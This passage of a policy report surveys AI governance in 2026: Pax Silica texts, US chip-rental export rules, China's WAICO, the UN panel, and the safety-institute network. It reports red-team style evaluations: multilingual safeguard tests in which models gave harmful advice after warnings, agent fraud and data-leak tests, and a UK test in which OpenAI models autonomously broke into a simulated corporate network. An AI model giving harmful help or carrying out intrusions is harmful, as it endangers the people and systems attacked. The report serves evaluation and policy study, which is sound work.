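| Access for partners | Members will try to provide the "full stack" | More access to compute, joint exports | "Mutually beneficial access", in the preamble |
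| Barriers to outsiders | Coordinated enforcement against "countries or entities of concern" | None | Protection from theft, illicit transfer and "hostile actors" |
| Regulation of AI | Not covered | "Pro-innovation" | A proposed working group on "pro-innovation" policy |
| Nearest wording to AI safety | "Trustworthy systems" | "Secure and trusted" AI | "Misuse" of sensitive technologies |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

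The founding declaration, which NE Global reprints, is mostly a list of beliefs and intentions. Members encourage joint projects at every stage of the supply chain, from refining minerals to building frontier models. They want to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on a supplier that could threaten to cut them off. They also intend to use only data networks that no country of concern controls, and to coordinate how they enforce their own rules on sensitive technology.

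The June text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is more about business. Its signatories support regulation that promotes investment, plan joint research on energy and minerals, and hope to export AI systems together. They also endorse trusted models, whether or not the weights are published.

The San Francisco Declaration returns to security and is more specific than the other two. It treats a technology as sensitive if a hostile actor who obtained it, by theft or otherwise, would gain a real military or intelligence edge or could put unfair economic pressure on the signatories. It also covers critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. It calls AI "super intelligence", a term that the Trump administration adopted by executive order in September (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US,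 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). A footnote allows for signatories that prefer the older name.

The signatories resolved to set up working groups without naming them in the declaration. The introduction reprinted by Tulsa Today lists five proposed groups:

- pro-innovation policy
- AI adoption in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

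None of the three texts sets a safety requirement for AI models, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, staying below a threshold, or reporting accidents. "Trustworthy" and "trusted" mostly describe suppliers and equipment that a rival government does not control. The San Francisco Declaration comes closest because it raises concern about theft. A thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards, so guarding weights better would improve safety. But no commitment in these documents covers a model that is dangerous in its owner's hands. The working group on security and resilience could take up model testing, though its name could equally refer to cyberattacks and supply failures.

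The June statement may even discourage stricter rules. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to ANI's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*. In an interview quoted by Brussels Report (2026), he also presented Pax Silica as an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, arguing that the compact's emphasis on digital sovereignty would lead countries to duplicate one another's investments. But the statement does not require signatories to repeal any rules. Finland signed it and remains subject to the European Union's AI Act, which places legal duties on the makers of the most capable models.

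Helberg calls Pax Silica an "action platform" rather than another international bureaucracy. In June, he announced $50 million for PaxPass, a system to check and speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama, and a training programme for manufacturers with Stanford University. Bean lists the common criticisms, that the coalition is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but considers it the best-placed group of its kind. The coalition may well work as a way of moving cargo and money, but it has no procedure for sharing safety knowledge among its members, let alone with China.

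China criticised the San Francisco Declaration as exclusive, but its Foreign Ministry would not say whether Xi planned to raise it with Trump. According to Tseng, spokesperson Mao Ning replied only that the two sides were in communication about their meeting.

### From country tiers to rented chips

The coalition's texts leave the sale of chips to national law, which in practice means American law. The Biden administration had tried to settle the question for the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers, which Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) sets out:

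- Eighteen allies could buy as many advanced chips as they liked.
- About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could expect a refusal.
- Everyone else had a national quota, which a government could double by making security commitments to Washington.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists Canada and Taiwan as allies, but not Singapore, Israel, India, Qatar or the UAE. Half of the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration were therefore in the middle tier less than two years before signing.

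The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Its replacement took effect on November 19, 2026, and deals mainly with the rental of chips. For several years Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips because data centres there were serving customers in China.

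The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

TPP is the Commerce Department's measure of a chip's computing power. It multiplies the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and

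12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports the same figure. By this measure, the Diffusion Rule's standard quota of 790 million TPP would have allowed a middle-tier country about 49,000 H100s.

A cluster of 750 H100s is small by the standards of frontier AI. Running at 40% of peak speed, it would need about five months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1. The threshold allows ordinary business use and modest research, but a laboratory training a frontier model would need many times more chips.

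According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the limit applies to the combined total for all of a data centre's restricted customers. Suppose a data centre in Spain rents 400 H100s to one Chinese company and 400 to another. Neither exceeds 750 alone, but together they do, so the supplier needs a licence. Moving half the chips to a second building would not help if the two sites shared their work, because the rule counts linked data centres as one. If the Chinese customers arrived after the chips did, the Spanish owner would have to apply for the licence. If the owner refused to say who its customers were, the supplier would have to resolve that before shipping. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence.

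One exemption lets a Chinese company rent chips without limit for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify.

Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence, whoever the buyer's customers are. The Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports.

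The legal basis is uncertain, for much the same reason as with Fable 5. The department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and Congress has not yet passed the Remote Access Security Act. The department now says that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, when it restricted chips bought "for an entity" based in China. It also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule, and WilmerHale takes this announcement as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

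### Members that still need a licence

The department released the rule within a day of the San Francisco signing. Singapore had just joined nine partners in calling the protection of sensitive technology a shared endeavour, but the rule listed it among the places from which the technology was likely to leak. Licensing officials will decide applications involving Singapore case by case. According to National Law Review (2026), they will consider American security and foreign policy, how good the country's export controls are, and how well it cooperates on enforcement.

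The UAE has a different arrangement. In July, the department moved it into a more trusted group of countries but kept the licence requirement for AI chips, with exceptions for approved buyers. These buyers are government agencies, eight American technology companies, and the Emirati firms G42 and Core42, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). G42 and Core42 are approved for 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again. Other buyers need a licence, which officials will normally grant. The department cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its promise to prevent diversion as reasons for this treatment. The UAE had also agreed to match its purchases with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

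Israel, another founder, is affected by a separate part of the rule. Chip factories now need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless an approved or authorised company designed them. Companies based in Israel can't get authorised status, although Taiwanese ones can, so in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that don't already have approval.

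Some outsiders get better terms than these members. Canada is not on any of the lists of countries that need a licence. Bahrain was on one in January 2025, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025), but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a presumption of approval for such countries unless they are under an arms embargo. The coalition had not admitted Bahrain by June, but if Bahrain's classification has not changed since January 2025, it can expect an easier decision than Singapore, a founding member.

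Requiring licences for partner countries can be reasonable, because a government can be loyal while companies on its territory resell chips, and a licence checks the companies. But it means that membership in Pax Silica signals political alignment without giving members a right to chips or any control over them. Pax Silica is still mostly a promise to form a technology club. In CoCom every member could block a sale, whereas the United States alone decides who gets its chips and can add countries to the list without asking its partners.

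### Do models spread while hardware divides?

A September 2026 commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin argued that AI hardware is dividing into blocs while models keep spreading across them. The November rule fits the claim about hardware, but the division is incomplete. Since January 2026, the United States has licensed some chips for China on conditions published in the Federal Register (2026). For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. Chinese companies can also rent up to the threshold at any number of unconnected data centres. However, they can expect a refusal for the best chips.

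Anybody can download a model with published weights without going through export licensing. The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of the most advanced models, but only those that their developers kept private, and the November rule abolished that control too. *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) reports that 25 technology companies and other bodies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged the US government in July not to prohibit open-weight models. They argued that openness lets many researchers look for faults. Nvidia, at least, also has a commercial motive, since people who run their own models need chips.

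This is much less true of the strongest models. Britain's lobbying over Fable 5 and the wait of foreign companies for Mythos 5 show that foreign users can suddenly lose access to a model that runs on its developer's computers. The November rule also covers some models indirectly. If a French company rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese firm or supply one to it, the chips may count as serving China. So the blocs are dividing over the best models as well as the best chips, and only the weaker, published models still spread freely.

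The two halves are also connected because developers need chips to train the next model. Many of the best published models come from China, whose developers have relied partly on chips rented abroad. If the new rule works, there may be fewer strong Chinese models to download, or they may arrive later.

This uneven split complicates safety because each bloc can decide who buys its chips, but people in both will run models that the other side trained and tested, perhaps under rules like those of the two invented blocs. Export licences don't let a government inspect a model that its citizens have already downloaded from abroad. The government would need some influence over how foreign developers test their models before publishing them, and none of the Pax Silica texts includes this as a goal.

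### Could chip licences enforce safety rules?

Proposals such as *Chips for Peace* would use the supply of chips to gain that influence. Most of the necessary mechanisms did not exist when O'Keefe and Belfield wrote in 2024, but the November rule has created many of them. Data centres abroad must identify their customers and those customers' owners. The government also keeps some control over chips after they are sold, because a change of use can require new permission. For the five added countries, suppliers to American-owned buyers report the product, quantity, computing power and final user every month.

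MENA Startup Digest's *UAE, Qatar, and Bahrain Sign Key US-Led Pact* describes a UAE proposal for a platform that would use cryptographic tracking to show where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The platform would replace periodic audits, and the UAE offers it as a model for other members. Malaysia will require its data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use.

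One more condition would turn this into a safety rule. The department could, for example, license a large cluster only if any developer training a frontier model on it had passed specified tests and agreed to report accidents. A developer that broke this agreement would lose access to new chips, a heavier penalty than most regulators can impose. The Diffusion Rule is a partial precedent, since it was meant to give chips and models to buyers willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2025). The recommender exemption shows that the department is already willing to distinguish between uses of the same chip.

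The present rules depend on who the user is and hardly at all on how carefully it behaves. A Chinese laboratory that tested every model thoroughly and published the results would still face a presumption of denial. An American company could train a model in Singapore without testing it, and the rule would require only a monthly report from its supplier. The rule gives neither of them a reason to do more safety work. When officials assess an application from one of the five added countries, they consider that country's export controls and its help with enforcement. The published criteria do not mention AI safety.

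The records would be easy to reuse for safety, but access to chips would be harder to use as an incentive. China would have to believe that a laboratory that met the tests would get the chips, and the United States would have to give up much of its ability to hold China back. The offer of chips would also lose value as China made better ones of its own. The United States would have to apply the same tests to its own companies, which the rule now exempts abroad and which need no export licence for chips at home.

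## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the United Nations track

On July 16, 2026, three weeks after the Pax Silica summit in Washington, 29 governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Unlike the American-led Pax Silica coalition, WAICO cannot grant or refuse access to chips, and any country can apply to join. The United Nations had set up two AI bodies in August 2025. Neither WAICO nor the UN has yet written a binding safety rule for AI developers.

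### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said at the time that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. No country formally announced that it would join for a year, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Kazakhstan's AI ministry put the draft agreement online for public comment until July 15, according to Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*. The minister signed it the day after comments closed.

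Eight more countries signed two weeks later, mostly through their ambassadors in Beijing, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table uses the regions in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

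| Region | Signed on July 16 | Signed on July 30–31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
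| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November, 38 countries had signed. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 have nearly half of the world's land and people, though China alone accounts for a large part of that population. Many governments came to Shanghai without signing. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives to that week's conference.

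### What the agreement provides

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, analysed the text article by article. WAICO has four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to all, to create fair conditions for developing it, to narrow the gap in access between countries, and to deal jointly with its risks. It covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with countries that supply it, encouraging open-source development, and aligning members' governance rules and technical standards.

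The work on standards could eventually produce a shared safety standard, but the listed functions do not include testing models, setting a threshold for their release, collecting accident reports or penalising developers. After Li's proposal, an article on the legal site Völkerrechtsblog suggested a treaty body with authority to harmonise safety standards, but the signatories agreed only to coordinate theirs.

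A Council of all WAICO members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council must first try for consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. If all 38 signatories were members, the quorum would be 26, and if only 26 attended and all voted, 18 votes could carry a decision. No member, including China, has a veto. Russia, which can block additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list by itself, would need allies to block a WAICO decision.

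The WAICO agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, which Magliveras considers a problem. With three members, two would make a quorum, and one vote could carry a decision if the other member abstained. The first members to ratify can also write the rules of procedure and the financial regulations before others join. Developing countries that joined the Montreal Protocol late got its terms changed, but they had bargaining power because their use of ozone-destroying chemicals was growing. Few countries that join WAICO late will have a frontier AI laboratory to bargain with.

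Members pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into ten classes, plus one for the poorest. The Council can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, as long as the money does not distort WAICO's aims. If the Council approved, an AI company could therefore help fund the body that coordinates the standards the company has to meet.

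Any state can apply for membership, and the agreement lists no criteria, but the Council has to approve each application. The Council can fall back on a vote, so one hostile member could not keep an applicant out the way China has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By contrast, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a forum founded mostly by rich democracies, admits new countries only by consensus of the existing members (OECD, 2024).

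### Ratification and first offers

China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first signatory to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). On November 18, Russia's government published a decree accepting the agreement, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

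It is unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives November 26 as the agreement's effective date. But the Russian decree took effect that day, so the article may have confused the two. No third country appears to have announced its ratification by early December. The guidelines that Ma promised in 2025 have not appeared either.

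So far China has made the concrete offers itself. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the training places were split evenly among WAICO's other signatories, each would get about 27 a year. Veronika Blablová, interviewed in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mostly formalises AI projects that China was already running with individual countries.

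### A map of AI governance bodies

A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI governance bodies and documents. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They gave each case four main scores:

- **Breadth** runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state.
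- **Orientation** adds the emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracts the emphasis on rights and safety. Each of the five can be 0, 0.5 or 1.
- **Development** runs from 0 to 2 and measures the emphasis on closing the gap between countries.
- **Formality** gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Body or document | Breadth | Orientation | Development | Formality |
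|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | 1.00 | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative | 1.00 | +1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | 1.00 | +1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 1.00 | 0.0 | 2 | 3 |
| African Union's AI strategy | 0.33 | +1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | 0.50 | −1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | 0.33 | −2.0 | 0 | 5 |

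Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, because no existing organisation combines membership open to all, no test of values and a policy of putting development first. None of the eight Western or like-minded cases got the top score for development. This is the study's most useful result, because it helps explain why a government with no frontier laboratory might find WAICO more attractive than a forum on the risks of frontier models.

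Whether WAICO's place is empty depends heavily on the authors' judgement. UNESCO's recommendation is just as open and scores only half a point less on orientation than China's 2023 initiative, which the study places beside WAICO. Half a point is the smallest possible change in one of the five ratings. The orientation scale also leans positive because it adds three qualities and subtracts two, so a document that gave all five full weight would score +1, the same as UNESCO's. The study did not test whether other people would score the cases the same way, though its data were published so that others could try.

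The breadth score measures the admission rule, not the number of members. WAICO received the full 1.00 before any country except China had committed to it, while the African Union, with 55 member states, received 0.33.

The subtraction matters more for safety standards. An organisation that gave full weight to sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and none to rights, would score +2, the same as one that gave full weight to sovereignty and development and none to the other three. The score therefore cannot show how seriously WAICO takes safety.

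Guey and colleagues also predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries, that it would set no political conditions for joining, and that few of its members would belong to GPAI. All three predictions have been correct so far, though the first two were fairly easy to make given what China had already announced. The study's formality score is out of date because the July agreement provides, on paper, for everything on the study's list, including a secretariat and voting rules.

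### Is WAICO a counter-bloc?

There is a good case that China meant WAICO as a counter-bloc, formed by outsiders in response to their exclusion. *China Plants The Flag* points out that no major Western democracy joined WAICO and reports that Xi told the Shanghai conference to oppose the overstretching of national security. CEIAS also quotes him as saying that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that China is building parallel institutions to make state control of information look normal.

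WAICO's timing is consistent with a response to American chip controls, though not to Pax Silica, which came later. Xi's 2023 initiative came a year after the first broad American controls on AI chips, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative, according to Xinhua. Li proposed WAICO six months after the Biden administration issued its Diffusion Rule. None of WAICO's first 37 signatories was among the eighteen allies that the rule exempted from quotas.

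Western countries stayed out by choice. Ludovika, a Hungarian university publication, attributes the American absence to Washington's opposition to AI regulation, and the European Union's to its binding law, which it considers unlikely to be compatible with WAICO. WAICO also withholds very little from them. Anyone can download the open-weight Chinese models that Xi was promoting, and the agreement does not ask members to refuse American technology. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing, which gave the organisation some standing, but his presence was not an endorsement by the UN's members.

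Several WAICO signatories also belong to groups on the US side. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica summit's statement on AI opportunity in Washington, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. He also signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, according to a Chinese statement reprinted in EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*. The overlap is only partial, because a country could sign the Washington statement without joining Pax Silica. None of the ten countries behind the San Francisco Declaration was among WAICO's first 37 signatories.

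WAICO's membership also overlaps with groups other than Pax Silica. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI. Georgia was one of the first countries to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is based on human rights. Kenya helped found the American-launched network of AI safety institutes in 2024. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that some analysts see as WAICO's parent, has split over joining WAICO. Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa signed, while India and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica instead.

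WAICO therefore looks like a counter-bloc in China's strategy, but most of its members do not behave like part of one. Kazakhstan's government wanted to exchange good practice and narrow its technological gap, and it could seek computing power in Washington and training in Shanghai at the same time. American policy could still push such countries closer to China. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which signed the WAICO agreement in July, are among the five countries where the November chip rule requires a licence because of the risk of diversion. The rule cannot explain their decision to sign, but it gives them another reason to want a second supplier.

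### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two AI bodies originated in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The Assembly set out their mandates in Resolution 79/325 on August 26, 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve as individuals. They review existing research on AI's opportunities and risks and publish an annual report, which must be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies and researchers discuss the report and compare policies. Like WAICO, both bodies deal only with civilian AI.

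The panel cannot inspect a laboratory or test a model that its developer keeps private. It would contribute to safety by giving rival governments the same account of the evidence. They would still have to choose a risk threshold, even if they agreed on how likely a model is to help someone make a virus.

The United States has opposed this track. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American objection seems exaggerated, since the panel can only write reports, but a government that expects those reports to lead to rules has a reason to object early.

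China supports the UN track and presents WAICO as supporting it too. One of WAICO's functions is to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI governance. China and Zambia also lead a group at UN headquarters that promotes AI training for developing countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, a forum hosted by China, makes the fuller case. Led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, it calls for a safety framework centred on the UN and blames export controls for making countries less willing to cooperate. Caster is more sceptical and thinks China prefers the UN processes that governments control to those in which companies and civil society also have a say.

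The Global Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Its mandate required only a summary by the co-chairs, and governments will not try to negotiate common understandings until around the second session, planned for New York in 2027. Magliveras argues that neither body can produce binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty. He thinks this leaves an opening for WAICO, because the UN would find it hard to ignore any legally binding principles WAICO adopted.

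### Does wide membership make the rules thin?

Guey and colleagues describe WAICO as accepting thin rules in exchange for many members. This is the usual argument about broad agreements, and it fits the UN track well. It explains WAICO less well, since even a group as small as the ten Pax Silica members that signed the San Francisco Declaration set no safety requirement for models. Both groups have thin safety rules mainly because their members had other goals, which were secure supply chains for Pax Silica and access to AI for WAICO.

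WAICO's members have a reason to want strict rules, since most of them use models built in other countries and are likely to use more Chinese ones. Blablová told CEIAS that, according to several studies, some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak (prompt into bypassing their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged more rigorous testing. A rule that developers must test a model before publishing its weights would put almost no burden on Kenya or Indonesia, since neither has a frontier developer, and it would protect their citizens and everyone else who downloads the model.

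On paper, the countries that use Chinese models could outvote China to get a testing rule, a power that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's customers never had over their suppliers. In practice, these countries would hesitate to offend the country that hosts the organisation and trains their officials, and it is unclear whether a Council decision would bind a member that voted against it. A testing rule therefore probably depends on China wanting one, which it might if foreign buyers began to avoid Chinese models because of their weak safeguards.

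Even then, the rule would not reach the American laboratories. WAICO's wide membership has so far earned it legitimacy mostly among countries that have no frontier models to regulate, and the United States, which has the most, has refused to accept even the UN's authority. Blablová expects safety norms to spread more through the models themselves than through documents, as countries build their services on Chinese systems and adopt the safeguards in them. If she is right, the tests that Chinese developers run before releasing a model will matter more to WAICO's members than any agreement they sign in Shanghai.

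## Who tests frontier models: the safety institutes and a proposed American standards body

Frontier developers usually test their own models before release. In some countries, a government safety institute also tests them for dangerous capabilities and develops methods for doing so. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It and nine others compare methods in an international network. But Washington and the American companies decide which American models the institutes can test before release. In July 2026, the head of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body whose tests foreign developers might eventually have to pass too.

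### The international network

The network began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. All ten were still members when the network met in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing and names Britain as the network's coordinator. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes that year. The American institute, CAISI, belongs to the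 standards agency NIST. In a statement about the network, NIST (2026) promised that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

The network's members try to agree on how to test models, but the network cannot approve or block one. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points the members had agreed on by February 2026. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. The members had not agreed on how much to publish about a test for a dangerous capability.

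They completed their first guidance document in July. It advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model and keeping records. It covers one of the six parts of a safety standard, the test, and some of another, the disclosure. The members have not agreed on how dangerous a model may be before its developer has to hold it back.

### What the joint tests compared

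The members have published three joint tests. The United States, Britain and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024, and two larger exercises followed in 2025.

| | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safeguards in ten languages | AI agents: fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |
| Leader | Singapore | Singapore (fraud and leaks), Britain (hacking) |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two for fraud and leaks, two for hacking, all unnamed |
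| What was the same | Source prompts, scoring criteria, guide for human reviewers | Source tasks, scoring criteria, starting settings for the hacking test |
| What differed | Language, local law, some of the computing set-up | Language, randomness, token limits, instructions, tools |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the February exercise. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether the two models would help with things like violent crime or breaches of privacy. A third AI model scored the answers, and then people who knew the language scored them again. On average, the human reviewers accepted 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's.

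The automated judge and the human reviewers disagreed about 19% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the model had given a warning followed by harmful advice, and the judge had rated the answer acceptable because of the warning. Automated judges cost less than human reviewers for testing thousands of answers, so two governments using the same questions but different judges could easily report different levels of safety.

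Canada found a subtler problem with a prompt meant to catch models that would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for infringement there. Tests for help with biological weapons should work better across countries, because the danger of a virus doesn't depend on national law.

The July exercise moved on to agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, in the fraud and leaks test, the safer of the two models handled at most 57% of tasks safely in any language, and the other at most 35%. The automated judges disagreed with human reviewers roughly a quarter of the time.

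For the hacking test, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models the same starting conditions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that each model had ten attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of words) per attempt. Each institute then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference. Making the output more random hurt one model and hardly affected the other. The models also ran into faults in the test software on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

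AISI cites a lesson from the earlier exercises, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Institutes could disagree over a detail as small as a token limit, and joint tests are useful because they show which of these details matter.

### Who runs the tests

Member institutes have not all had the same role. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used the published record to identify what each institute did in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the July exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national wealth does not explain the difference, and the documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger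 part. The automated judges in the July exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya supplied the Kiswahili speakers, but India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, is not a member.

The United States took no part in the July exercise, though the hacking test used CAISI's version of one benchmark. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole network. Smaller groups have continued testing. Singapore AISI describes a test with South Korea of whether agents leak data while doing 12 ordinary office and customer-service tasks.

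China does not belong to the network either. Its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025 and is a coalition of universities and research institutes rather than a single government testing office. The network has tested models in Chinese without it. In the February exercise, which covered two non-Chinese models, Australia ran its own Mandarin test and Canada analysed the Cantonese results.

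The network publishes its guidance, so a Chinese laboratory could follow it without joining, much as governments outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group copy its control lists. But following the guidance would not give an outsider early access to a model.

### What early access made possible

AISI's work on two OpenAI models in late 2026 shows the value of that access. Its staff had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The fictional company did secret commercial research, and the attacker had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator who controlled the research computers. AISI had deliberately left no way in. It expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity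 test in five hours*.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that both models succeeded without human help in every completed run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

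In some ways, the test was easier than an attack on a well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was watching the network for intruders, one of Windows' protections was off, and a mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal servers sooner than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured, since a bigger budget or a skilled human partner might have improved the results.

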